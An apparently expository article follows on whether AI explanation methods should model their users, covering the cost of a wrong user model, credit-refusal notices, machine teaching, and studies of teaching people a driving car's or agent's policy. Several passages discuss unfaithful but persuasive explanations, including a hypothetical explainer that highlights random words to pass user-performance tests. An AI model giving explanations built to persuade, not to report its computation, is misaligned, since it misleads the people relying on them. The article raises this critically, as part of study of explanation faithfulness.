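# Whether explanation methods should model their users, and what a wrong user model costs

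## What it means for an explanation to model its user

Explanation methods are techniques for giving people an account of why an AI system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. The field that develops them is explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because doctors, borrowers, engineers and regulators have to decide whether to rely on an output, contest it or repair the system, and nobody can understand most modern machine-learning systems by reading their parameters.

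A creditor in the United States that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Lenders have brought opaque machine-learning systems into these decisions, and researchers have proposed explanation methods for writing the notices, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) recount in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A notice can start from a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a signed score for its contribution to the output. LIME and SHAP are common methods for computing these scores. If an invented applicant's scores were +8 for income, −20 for existing debt and −14 for a missed payment last year, the lender would name the debt and the missed payment as the principal reasons.

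The scores may be wrong about the system. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the AI system computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A text generator trained on human-written justifications can produce very plausible reasons with no guarantee that they match the computation. But accurate scores can also mislead the applicant. She might take the +8 for income to mean that a pay rise would get her the loan, when the system refuses everyone with a recent missed payment.

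To test whether people have drawn the right conclusions, researchers often use forward simulation, in which the user predicts what the AI system will output or do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) covers both this method and counterfactual simulation, in which the user sees one case with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the case. The applicant who wonders whether the bank would accept her without the debt is asking a counterfactual question.

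Some explanation methods try to prevent misreadings with a user model, which is the explainer's representation of what the person receiving the explanation knows, how they draw conclusions, or what they want. A user model is different from a mental model, which is the user's own picture of how the AI system behaves and is usually what an explanation is meant to improve. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) calls an explanation introspective if it rests only on the AI's own beliefs, and extrospective if the explainer also considers what it knows about the user's beliefs.

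### What a user model contains

A user model can be right about one aspect of a person and wrong about another, so it pays to keep the aspects apart.

How much an explanation tells a user depends on what the user already knows. *Finding Uncommon Ground* points out that if an explanation repeats facts the user already has, the user learns that the system shares those beliefs but not why it reached a different conclusion. The applicant, for example, knows about her debt but may not know that somebody recorded a payment as missed.

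Two people with the same knowledge can still reason differently from the same display. One reader of a feature attribution adds up all the scores, while another looks only at the largest. People reading a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions about the input, tend to take the feature in the top question for the most important one. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) recalls this well-documented mistake, which people make even though the tree describes the system exactly.

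A user model also includes the user's goals and what it would take for them to act on an explanation. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) match audiences to the outputs they can use: developers need analysis of individual data points, clinicians need explanations in terms of medical features, and policymakers need summaries of the whole system. The time and effort needed to act also vary within one audience. One applicant may be able to correct a false record with a phone call, while another needs two years to pay off a debt.

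Of the things a user model can include, designers most often account for limits of memory and attention, usually by shortening the explanation. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) gives the example of a researcher who cuts a forty-level decision tree down to its top ten levels. The cut is based on a guess about how much a person can take in, even if nobody writes that guess down as a user model.

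### The objective, and the cost of a wrong user model

Let S(*x*, *u*) be how well user *u* does after receiving explanation *x*, less whatever effort the explanation costs them. "Doing well" might mean forward-simulation accuracy or a good decision; the designer has to say which. The explainer has no direct access to the real user *u*. It works with an assumed user *a*, and the general objective is to choose, from the explanations available,

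*x*(*a*) = the explanation *x* that maximises S(*x*, *a*).

A misspecified user model is one that differs from the real user in a way that can change this choice. The cost of misspecification is how much worse the real user does with the explanation chosen for the assumed user than with the best available one:

cost = max over *x* of S(*x*, *u*) − S(*x*(*a*), *u*).

The loss from a wrong user model is how much worse the real user does than with the best available explanation, so it is never negative. It is zero whenever the same explanation is best for both the assumed and the real user. For example, if every applicant does best with the same two-line notice, an explainer can be badly wrong about an applicant's schooling without any loss. Whether the user model was worth building is a separate question that depends on what the user would have received without one.

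An invented example shows how much those comparisons can differ. An AI system accepts or refuses applications, and an explainer can show users either a short rule or a table of weights. The figures are the users' accuracy in forward simulation.

| | Short rule | Table of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80% | 50% |
| Experts | 70% | 95% |

Novices do no better than chance with the table. Experts can use the table and find the rule too crude. Accuracy therefore falls by 30 percentage points when a novice is mistaken for an expert, and by 25 when an expert is mistaken for a novice.

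Now let half the users be novices and half experts. The rule for everyone gives (80 + 70) / 2 = 75%, and the table for everyone gives 72.5%, so the rule is the best single explanation. Perfect tailoring gives (80 + 95) / 2 = 87.5%. Real explainers have to guess, so suppose this one identifies a user's type correctly with probability *q*, whichever type it is. A novice then scores 0.80*q* + 0.50(1 − *q*) = 0.50 + 0.30*q*, and an expert scores 0.95*q* + 0.70(1 − *q*) = 0.70 + 0.25*q*. The average is

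0.60 + 0.275*q*.

That comes to 82% at *q* = 0.8, clearly better than showing everyone the rule, but only 73.75% at *q* = 0.5, which is worse. Tailoring is better only when *q* exceeds 0.15 / 0.275, or about 0.55.

The threshold depends only on the people whom the explainer labels as experts, since everyone else gets the rule under either policy. Each true expert among them gains 25 points and each mislabelled novice loses 30, so tailoring helps only if the label is right more than 30 times in 55. The accuracy this requires depends on the mix of users. If nine users in ten are novices, most people labelled as experts are mislabelled novices unless the explainer is very accurate, and *q* must exceed about 0.92. The most that tailoring can gain also shrinks to 2.5 points, from 79% with the rule for everyone to 81.5% with perfect tailoring. An explainer with *q* = 0.8 would now lower the average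 to 75.6%, even though it distinguishes experts from novices as well as before.

### Whether every method already has a user model

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, hold that all XAI methods have a model of the learner, explicit or implicit, so none can avoid guessing about its user. This model is often part of the loss function, the quantity the method minimises. The paper proposes Bayesian Teaching, a framework in which the explainer favours explanations likely to lead a modelled learner to the intended conclusion.

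Some familiar explanation methods can be read as containing a model of the user. LIME approximates a complex system near one input with a linear formula and presents the formula's weights. To choose the best weights, it turns them back into a decision boundary and measures how well that boundary matches the system's own. This amounts to modeling the user as someone who combines the weights exactly as the linear formula does. SHAP assumes a similar user, who adds up the scores, but imposes extra mathematical conditions that only one set of scores can meet. The oddest user model is in RISE, which explains image classifiers by masking parts of the picture. It scores a mask by passing the masked picture back through the classifier, so the network that the viewer is trying to understand also stands in for the viewer.

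The designers of a linear approximation need not have believed that people add up weights in their heads, so a sceptic can say that attributing this assumption to the method only redescribes it. But the assumption matters once somebody uses the scores to predict the system, and Yang and colleagues want it stated openly so that researchers can test it against real users. Their proposed test includes explanations that the learner model marks as harmful as well as those it marks as helpful, because accuracy on good explanations alone is weak evidence for the model. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes the same gap from the user's side. It separates an explanation's mechanism, how it derives and communicates information, from its function, what the recipient comprehends, and observes that researchers release explanation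 tools to unknown users without knowing how those users will interpret the results.

Yang and colleagues also warn that always choosing the top-scoring explanation is not robust when the user model is wrong. Probabilistic selection can do better on average. In the example above, an explainer that assumes everyone is an expert and always chooses the top-scoring explanation shows everyone the table. If it instead chooses at random, in proportion to how well each explanation works for experts, it shows the table about 58% of the time. Novices then score about 63% instead of 50%, and experts score about 84% instead of 95%.

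### Explanation as communication

Philosophers have usually looked for explanation in relations in the world and treated the audience as a side issue. Michael Strevens (2008) compared the study of communicative conventions to astronomers' study of atmospheric distortion, which is worth doing because it helps them see the stars more clearly. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) quotes this comparison but starts instead with what a speaker is doing when she answers somebody's "why?".

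Bob asks Alice why she is tanned, and she replies that she was just in Rome. The answer works because Bob can infer that it was sunny and that she spent hours outdoors. If he knows that it rained in Rome all week, or already knew about the trip, the same reply is still true but doesn't answer his question.

The formal account gives the listener a probability for each causal situation that might be the real one. When he hears "because of A", he drops every situation in which A was not a cause and rescales the rest. He also has a decision problem, which consists of a set of actions and a reward for each action in each situation, and he tends towards the action with the highest expected reward. The speaker looks for the message that will earn him the most, minus the cost of producing and processing it. In the full version the listener goes one step further and reasons about why she chose that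 message. The goodness of an explanation is then

expected reward after hearing it − expected reward on prior beliefs alone.

It can be negative, in which case silence would have been better.

Their main example is a thatched house that burned down during a drought. Bob, a neighbor whose roof is also thatched, knows about the thatch and the drought but not how fires start. He gives equal probability to four possibilities: thatch alone causes fires, drought alone does, both together are necessary, or either is enough. In fact, both are necessary. Alice can cite the thatch or the drought. Both answers are true, and they are equally informative because each eliminates exactly one possibility. But they are not equally useful to Bob, who is deciding whether to replace his roof. Replacing it has a payoff of 0, while keeping it has a payoff of −1 if thatch plays a part in fires and +1 if it doesn't.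 The thatch answer eliminates the only possibility in which he should keep the roof, and the drought answer does not.

The value of each answer also depends on how Bob makes decisions. With these payoffs, a perfectly rational Bob replaces the roof whatever Alice says, because keeping it has a negative expected payoff even under his starting beliefs. The answers differ in value only if Bob chooses imperfectly. If he takes answers literally and the account's rationality parameter is 1, he replaces the roof with probability 0.62 after no answer, 0.73 after the thatch answer and 0.58 after the drought answer, so a true explanation can leave him worse off than none.

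Harding and colleagues add a second decision problem, in which Bob is deciding whether to move somewhere without droughts and the drought answer is the helpful one. If Alice wrongly assumes that he is worried about his roof, she would cite the thatch and, by the same calculation, cut his chance of choosing correctly from 0.73 to 0.58. The account allows her to divide her belief among several decision problems, but it takes her beliefs about Bob as given. It defines a good explanation for a particular listener but doesn't cover how a speaker, or a machine, should find out which listener it has.

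### Reporting the system and leaving interpretation to the reader

An objective built on the user's success doesn't require the explanation to be true. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) accepts this for some uses. A service robot, asked why it took the long way round a building, might answer that Fred told it to last week. If a pleasant user experience is all that matters, an explanation the user will accept may be better than the true one, as long as it is plausible enough. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a courtroom, where a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the system's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. This is more worrying if the explainer learns from people's decisions which explanations influence them.

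Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a hypothetical system that would pass a test of user performance while explaining nothing. It highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its output, choosing random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they rely on the system when it is correct and do better at their task, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgement of the explanation nor user performance.

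Forward simulation doesn't always prevent this trick. In a two-way task where users know the right answer, they could predict the system's errors from the punctuation alone. A stricter test removes the explanation before users make predictions, so they can rely only on what they have learned about the system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) did this with heat maps in its user study. The objection is therefore partly to careless definitions of success. The rest of it stands, because users can learn to predict a system well from factors the system doesn't use.

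Herman distinguishes descriptive explanations, which are as faithful to the system as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some fidelity to suit the user's knowledge or preferences. By this definition, even shortening an explanation makes it persuasive. People understand and trust explanations that match their expectations, so when those expectations are faulty, user evaluations can favor explanations that reflect the same faults. Herman suggests building the fully descriptive explanation first and adapting it in a separate step, so that developers control how much accuracy they give up. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, also want faithfulness assessed before anything else, partly because developers can do this without recruiting users.

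The view that an explanation's validity does not depend on its reader takes its purest form in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal causal workings. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own activations, layer by layer. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, and the definition makes no reference to the reader. Yet they grant that which valid explanation is best depends on the interpreter's concepts, prior beliefs and purposes. For example, someone who wants to steer a system roughly needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

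A report that is the same for everyone is also easier to share and criticise, as even advocates of user modelling concede. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) want language models to explain themselves in conversation while keeping track of what the user knows and finds confusing. They argue that an explainer without this knowledge has to rely on luck or verbosity. But they acknowledge that a private conversation, unlike a heat map or a list of rules, leaves nothing for others to examine unless the system writes a summary at the end. They also judge methods that inspect a system's internals to be better suited to high-stakes safety work, where the system might be deceptive.

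Even accurate reports get misread. Orgad and colleagues call understandability orthogonal to faithfulness, and *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) notes an implicit assumption in explanation generally, that the recipient's background knowledge fits the way the system is presented. An explanation that leaves interpretation to the reader still depends on that assumption.

Even faithfulness may depend on the reader. Shanklin and colleagues compare standard measures of faithfulness and show that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. Another deletes those features and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the lender's system refuses anyone with heavy debt and anyone with a missed payment, and the applicant has both. A notice that names only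 the debt passes the first check, because the debt alone is enough for a refusal. It fails the second, because the system would still refuse her without the debt. The right check depends on what "principal reason" implies about the system. A lender could settle that without a user model by working out what the law requires the phrase to mean. It could instead find out what applicants take the phrase to mean, which would be the beginning of a user model.

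## Examples of behaviour chosen to teach people what an agent will do

A refusal notice explains one decision, but a passenger in a self-driving car has to anticipate thousands, most of them in traffic that nobody has seen yet. One way to prepare people is to let them watch the system act. In this literature, an agent is a system that acts in one situation after another, and its policy is its rule for choosing each action. Nobody has time to watch an agent in every situation, so someone has to choose examples, and the right choice depends on what viewers will conclude from them.

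Machine teaching calculates which examples to show. It reverses the process of a learning algorithm, starting from a conclusion and finding the examples, usually as few as possible, that will lead a learner of a known kind to it. In the general objective, the explanation *x* is a set of examples and the assumed user *a* is a learning procedure. The teacher can know that procedure exactly if the learner is another program, but has to guess it if the learner is a person.

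### Wrong starting points and wrong learning rates

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, worked out which wrong guesses do the most damage. Their learner chooses among a fixed set of rules for sorting things into two classes, such as moths and butterflies. It starts with a score for each rule. Every labelled example multiplies the score of each rule that gets it wrong by 1 − η and leaves the other scores alone, so that

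score of a rule = starting score × (1 − η)^(number of examples the rule gets wrong).

η is the learning rate. At η = 1, a single counterexample eliminates a rule, while at η = 0.1 the rule keeps 90% of its score. To classify something new, the learner draws a rule at random in proportion to the scores. The teacher knows the right rule and wants the smallest set of examples that will bring the learner's expected error below a target ε. The teacher chooses the whole set in advance, so it has to calculate when the learner will have seen enough examples.

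Suppose the teacher is wrong about the starting scores, but each of its estimates lies between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true value. Devidze and colleagues prove that the learner's final error is then at most

ε × (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁).

They also prove that no comparable limit exists for the learning rate η. For any overestimate of η, there are learning problems in which the learner is still wrong about half the time when the teacher stops.

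Their proof needs only two rules, the right one and a wrong one that misclassifies every example. The table below uses invented numbers to show why it works. The true learning rate is 0.5, so each example halves the odds in favour of the wrong rule. The teacher stops when it calculates that these odds are at most 1 to 100, an error of about 1%. In the middle column, the teacher knows the learning rate, but the starting odds in favour of the wrong rule are four times as high as it thinks. In the right-hand column, the teacher knows the starting odds but thinks the learning rate is 0.75, which would cut the odds to a quarter with each example.

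| Odds for the wrong rule at the start, as the teacher sees them | Starting odds really four times higher | Learning rate really 0.5, not 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 7 examples, 3% error | 4 examples, 6% error |
| 16 to 1 | 11 examples, 3% error | 6 examples, 20% error |
| 256 to 1 | 15 examples, 3% error | 8 examples, 50% error |
| 4,096 to 1 | 19 examples, 3% error | 10 examples, 80% error |

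The mistake about the starting odds changes the result by a factor of four, which two more examples would cancel. The mistake about the learning rate compounds, doubling the gap between the true odds and the calculated ones with every example. The error is therefore largest in long lessons, which are the ones needed to correct stubborn misconceptions. A teacher who underestimates the rate wastes the learner's time instead. With even starting odds and an assumed rate of 0.25, it would show 17 examples when 7 would be enough.

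The bound in the result about starting points grows without limit as δ₁ approaches 1, which happens when the teacher gives almost no weight to a rule that the learner takes seriously. It therefore guarantees nothing when the teacher has never thought of the learner's misconception.

A teacher that assumes the wrong learning rate can misjudge which examples are useful and when to stop. Devidze and colleagues found that stopping at the wrong time seemed to be the main cause of failure. Their experiments used simulated learners, 160 images of moths and butterflies, and 67 candidate rules. They propose measuring the learner's progress during the lesson and stopping when the learner has reached the target.

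Unlike a person, even this learner never misapplies a rule. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) drop that assumption in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*. Their teacher uses an estimate of how often the learner makes such errors to look for examples that will probably lead it to a roughly correct conclusion. They compared several such protocols with how language models behaved in a few teaching sessions. Researchers on an earlier project had already studied how much precision an explainer should expect from people.

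### A simulated car and its imagined passengers

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, wanted people to learn the driving style of a simulated autonomous car that shares a three-lane highway with one other vehicle. The car picks the trajectory with the highest total reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as closeness to the other vehicle, acceleration, turning and distance from its goal. The weights, written θ, determine how the car trades these features off against each other. In the study, the weights made the car not overly cautious about keeping its distance. A passenger needs a feel for these trade-offs but doesn't need to know the numbers.

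Working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. (Reinforcement learning goes the other way, from rewards to behaviour.) Engineers normally use IRL to let machines infer what people want. Here the passenger does the inferring. A passenger who starts with beliefs P(θ) about the weights and then watches trajectories ξ₁ to ξₙ should end up with

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ).

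The car chooses up to ten of 21,216 traffic situations, one at a time, always picking the one in which its own driving would most increase the passenger's belief in the true weights. The user model is in the term P(ξ | θ), which is how plausible the passenger would find a trajectory ξ if the car had weights θ.

A passenger capable of exact inference gives a trajectory the value 1 if it is the best possible one under θ and 0 otherwise. That passenger needs only one example, because the algorithm finds a traffic situation in which every other candidate set of weights would have produced a slightly different trajectory. A person could hardly see such differences, let alone calculate which weights they rule out.

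Huang and colleagues therefore also imagined passengers who reason approximately. These passengers compare the trajectory they saw with the one that weights θ would have produced, and what matters is the distance *d* between the two. A deterministic passenger keeps θ if *d* is below some threshold τ and otherwise discards it. A probabilistic passenger never quite discards anything but multiplies the belief in θ by e^(−λ*d*), so that distant candidates fade. The distance itself can take three forms:

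- **Reward:** how much less the observed trajectory would earn under θ than the best trajectory under θ.
- **Euclidean:** the average physical gap between the two trajectories.
- **Strategy:** zero if both trajectories are the same manoeuvre, such as merging in front of the other car, and infinite if they are not.

With the strategy distance the deterministic and probabilistic passengers behave identically, which leaves five different approximate users.

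The constants τ and λ determine how much a passenger learns from one trajectory. They play the same role as the learning rate in Devidze and colleagues' model, so a teacher needs accurate values for them. Huang and colleagues did not measure them in people. They reasoned that people would benefit from several examples rather than one or two, so for each user model they chose the value that led to the most distinct examples, provided the examples after the first still added noticeably to the passenger's belief.

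### Crossing assumed users with actual users

Before recruiting anybody, Huang and colleagues had every kind of simulated passenger learn from the examples meant for every other kind, and from a random sequence. They scored each passenger by the probability it ended up assigning to the true weights. This shows directly how much a wrong user model hurts learning, because each column of the resulting grid shows how one actual user fares under every assumption the explainer might make.

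Each simulated passenger learned best from the examples chosen for that passenger, as the method guarantees. The passenger with exact inference learned equally well from every sequence, including the random one, so treating an exact reasoner as an approximate one did no harm beyond the extra viewing time. This result also counts against exact inference as a model of people, because it implies that the choice of examples hardly matters. The random sequence taught all the other simulated passengers very little. Examples chosen for a passenger who uses Euclidean distance worked well across the different kinds of passenger, so an explainer who doesn't know the passenger's kind can sensibly assume that one.

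The human study had 191 participants from the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 161 passed an attention check. Each participant watched the examples chosen for one of the six assumed users. Participants then saw six new traffic situations, each with four possible trajectories. They picked the trajectory they thought matched the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The score was the confidence rating for a correct answer and the negative of that rating for a wrong one.

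Most of the approximate models did little better than exact inference, but the best of them, the deterministic passenger with Euclidean distance, did significantly better (p = 0.025). The evidence for this model is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests, because Huang and colleagues picked it as the best of five on the same data, and a simple correction for five comparisons would require p below 0.01. But Euclidean distance had already been the most robust choice in the simulations. The number of examples was practically unrelated to performance (r = 0.03), so the approximate models did not benefit merely from showing more examples.

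Huang and colleagues also compared their user models with having no user model. They recruited another group, of whom 28 passed the attention check, to watch the car in eight random situations. To avoid an unrepresentative sequence, they generated a thousand and used one of median informativeness, as judged by the exact-inference model. The best user model scored higher than this baseline, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.23). The single example chosen for an exact reasoner seemed to teach people less than the random sequence did, so a poor user model may be worse than none.

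### The mistake that no imagined passenger could make

The individual answers showed that people who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to conclude wrongly that it always merged in front. When the test called for merging behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. The same thing happened with the other pairs of manoeuvres, such as staying behind a slow vehicle or changing lanes to pass it.

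Huang and colleagues then devised a count to capture this. For each manoeuvre, they counted the examples of it that a person had seen. If there were none, they used minus the number of examples of the opposite manoeuvre. The count correlated with performance at r = 0.83. They constructed it after looking at the data, so some of that fit is hindsight, but it fit far better than the plain number of examples.

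None of the user models could have predicted this. They all score a trajectory by its distance from what candidate weights θ would have produced, and for the true weights that distance is always zero. Watching the car can therefore never reduce a modelled passenger's belief in the true weights. No example counts as harmful under the measure that the algorithm maximises, so the algorithm could not screen out harmful ones. Testing the user models on harmful explanations as well as helpful ones, as Yang and colleagues propose, would have exposed the problem early.

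The repair was to reward coverage. The new objective is

P(true weights | examples) + *c* × (number of different manoeuvres among the examples).

The bonus *c* stays at zero until no further example would noticeably increase the passenger's modelled belief. Then the algorithm adds examples of the missing manoeuvres, still using the user model to choose which example of each to show. These few extra examples help protect against a wrong user model, but they would be wasted on a passenger who reasons as modelled. The designer needs a list of the agent's main manoeuvres but doesn't need to know how people generalise from them.

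Huang and colleagues tested the fix on two new groups, with a total of 53 participants after exclusions. People who saw examples chosen using both the user model and coverage did better than the original random group (p = 0.049). People who saw one random example of each type of manoeuvre did not do significantly better than that group (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that both coverage and the user model are useful.

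The statistics give this conclusion only weak support. One p-value just under 0.05 and another above it do not show that the two groups differ, and Huang and colleagues report no direct test between them. They acknowledge that they did not correct the 0.049 for multiple comparisons. For the overall effect of coverage they give p = 0.07, but the F statistic they report, 1.82 with 1 and 107 degrees of freedom, corresponds to about 0.18. The study's best evidence is about how people failed, and it leaves open how much the user model adds once the examples cover every manoeuvre.

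### Inferring aims or copying actions

A passenger who has seen the car cut in once and expects it always to cut in doesn't seem to be working out its trade-offs. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may partly learn the policy directly, without inferring the rewards behind it. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built a user model that learns this way and compared it with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Their explanations are policy summaries, small sets of situations paired with the agent's actions, meant to convey the whole policy.

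A reader who uses IRL infers the agent's goal from its behaviour. If the agent keeps heading for blue squares, this reader will predict the shortest route to a blue square, even from a corner that the summary never showed. A reader who uses imitation learning finds the situations in the summary that are most similar to the new one and predicts the same action, without inferring a goal. Lage and colleagues took this idea from the exemplar theory of classification in psychology, which holds that people categorise new objects by their similarity to remembered ones.

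These readers need different summaries. Each action the agent takes implies that it was worth at least as much as the alternatives, which constrains the rewards. For the IRL reader, the algorithm looks for a few short trajectories that together constrain the rewards as tightly as the full policy would. For the imitation reader, it adds one situation at a time, each time choosing the one that would most reduce the reader's errors on the situations not yet shown.

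Lage and colleagues gave both kinds of summary to both kinds of simulated reader in three tasks. The first was a gridworld, where an agent moves over a 9 × 9 board whose five tile colours carry different rewards. The second was a small version of *Pac-Man*. The third was a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent reads six biomarkers and decides which of two drugs to give, if any. Readers almost always predicted the policy best from the summary made for their own way of reasoning. The clearest exception was in *Pac-Man*, where the IRL reader did about as well with the imitation summary.

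Lage and colleagues left *Pac-Man* out of the human study because people would bring expectations about it, and they disguised the medical terms. They recruited 147 people on Mechanical Turk. Each saw one summary for one task, predicted nine actions and then described how they had decided. The table compares their accuracy with that of the simulated readers on the same nine predictions. Lage and colleagues had chosen the summaries and test situations to give the simulated readers a large advantage from matching.

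| Share of actions predicted correctly | HIV treatment | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated readers, matching summary | 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| Simulated readers, mismatched summary | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| People, imitation summary | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| People, IRL summary | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the HIV task, people did clearly better with the imitation summary (p < 0.001). This fits their own accounts, in which about 78% described a form of imitation, such as looking for the patient with the most similar blood tests, and only one person described anything like IRL. In the gridworld, the two summaries worked equally well. IRL was described by 27% of participants and imitation by 15%, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify.

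The gridworld participants who described IRL did no better with the IRL summary than with the other one, so the data don't suggest that the average hides a benefit to this group from a matching summary. They predicted 66% of the actions correctly, against 27% for those who described imitation. Only 20 people described IRL, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, an explainer that had correctly identified their general way of reasoning would have gained nothing measurable from it.

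The study also has no group whose summary came from a method without a user model, such as Huang and colleagues' random baseline. It shows that one user model was better than another for the HIV task, but it cannot show whether either was worth building.

### When people and programs look at different features

In the HIV task, the wrong summary lowered a simulated imitation reader's accuracy by 34 percentage points, from 0.67 to 0.33. For people, the difference was 12 points in that task and disappeared in the gridworld. Lage and colleagues attribute the smaller effect in people partly to the features they used and to ordinary cognitive limits.

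Imitation depends on which features a reader uses to judge similarity. The simulated reader compared the levels of the six biomarkers. People saw the biomarkers as bar charts, and while some compared the heights of the bars, others went by the overall shape of the chart. If two patients' charts have the same shape but one has low bars and the other has high bars, someone who compares shapes will consider the patients similar, while the simulated reader will treat them as very different. The algorithm had chosen the summary so that a new patient would usually resemble, by the simulated reader's measure, a patient who got the same treatment. By a person's own measure, the most similar patient in the summary might have received a different treatment. A person could therefore reason by imitation, as the user model assumed, and still lose much of the benefit.

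In the gridworld, some participants thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only tile colour mattered. Unexpected features may also have helped people. With mismatched summaries, the simulated readers got between 11% and 22% of the gridworld actions right, which is about as good as guessing or worse, whereas people got 37% or 38% with either summary. The effect was therefore smaller in people than in simulated readers, because people gained less from a matching summary and lost less from a mismatched one.

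Devidze and colleagues also prove that teaching gets only gradually worse as the teacher's picture of the features becomes less accurate, provided that a small shift in an example's features rarely changes how the candidate rules classify it. This result concerns small errors, whereas someone who reads the shape of a chart instead of its bar heights is using different features.

Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) studied larger mismatches in an experiment with 480 people, reported in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*. A program and a human student saw the same items on a grid, but sometimes in different layouts. The program revealed one labelled item per class, and the student labelled the rest. Students generally did better the more closely their layout matched the program's. The researchers also worked out how students would have done with less accurate teachers.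 A teacher that made no errors but had an alignment score of 0.3 led to about the same student accuracy as one that mislabelled 40% of the items but had a score of 0.8. The pattern was less clear when each class filled a column of the grid. Several students then filled in regular patterns like tilings, so the assumption that they would give each item the label of its nearest example was also wrong.

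### Testing the learner along the way

Devidze and colleagues dealt with an uncertain user model by watching the learner's progress, and Lage and colleagues likewise recommend involving people while choosing a summary. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) reviews several ways of doing this that machine-teaching researchers have since developed. Some teachers choose the next example based on the progress they observe, and others question the learner to estimate what it currently believes.

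In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) tested such a teacher on people. In one of their tasks, a delivery robot loses 1 point for every action and 3 for crossing mud. If it takes two extra actions to avoid the mud, a viewer can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions. If it drives through the mud to avoid a longer detour, the viewer can infer an upper limit on the penalty. After each lesson, the viewer predicts the robot's path in a new layout. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher corrects it, gives another demonstration aimed at the misunderstanding, and sets more tests.

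The user model is a particle filter, a large collection of guesses about what the viewer believes the rewards to be. Each demonstration and test answer reduces the weight of the guesses that conflict with it. Earlier work by the same group modelled people as exact IRL learners. That model permanently rules out a belief once a demonstration contradicts it, even if a test answer later shows that the viewer still holds it, whereas the particle filter can restore the belief.

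Lee and colleagues compared three groups of 68 people each. The first saw only demonstrations selected in advance, the second also took tests and received corrections, and the third received remedial demonstrations and tests as well. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same for all groups. They measured regret, which is how much reward a participant's predicted path would lose compared with the robot's actual path. Average regret was 0.42 in the first group, 0.29 in the second and 0.24 in the third. The third group's regret was 43% lower than the first's (p = 0.027), with most of the difference in the harder of the two tasks. The second group did not differ significantly from either of the others.

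This is better evidence for user models than the earlier studies offer, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the user model. Taking tests and seeing the right answers helps people learn regardless of what the teacher believes about them, and no group received remedial lessons chosen without the particle filter. The three groups rated their own understanding of the robot about equally, so these ratings didn't reflect the improvement.

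The particle filter can revise its estimate of what a viewer believes, but it still relies on the assumption that the viewer reasons by something like IRL. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, checked this assumption with a similar pair of tasks and Lee and colleagues' curriculum. Some participants had to explain their predictions in writing, and others also had to find and correct the error in a wrong path. Two coders sorted the 363 explanations. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 argued mostly in terms of rewards and costs, which fits the assumption. Two mostly copied earlier demonstrations, and the other eight mainly restated the task, commented on their own confusion or confidence, or fitted no category.

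Those who reasoned in the IRL style predicted the robot better than most of the others. Narayan takes the results as support for the IRL assumption, but allows that people who reason this way may simply be better at such tasks. The support is limited to small grids with a penalty for every step, much like the gridworld in which Lage and colleagues' participants also leaned towards IRL. Even here, 10 of 25 people mostly wrote something other than IRL-style reasoning. The teaching methods made no significant difference among the 39 participants.

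Other recent work keeps the Bayesian learner and tries to fit the summary to the individual. Qian, Huang and Unhelkar, in *PPS*, propose personalised policy summaries in place of a single summary for everyone. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein contributed a related method to *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). It draws a sample of reward functions that the user might currently believe in and scores each possible demonstration step by the ratio

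probability of the action under the true rewards / its average probability under the sampled beliefs.

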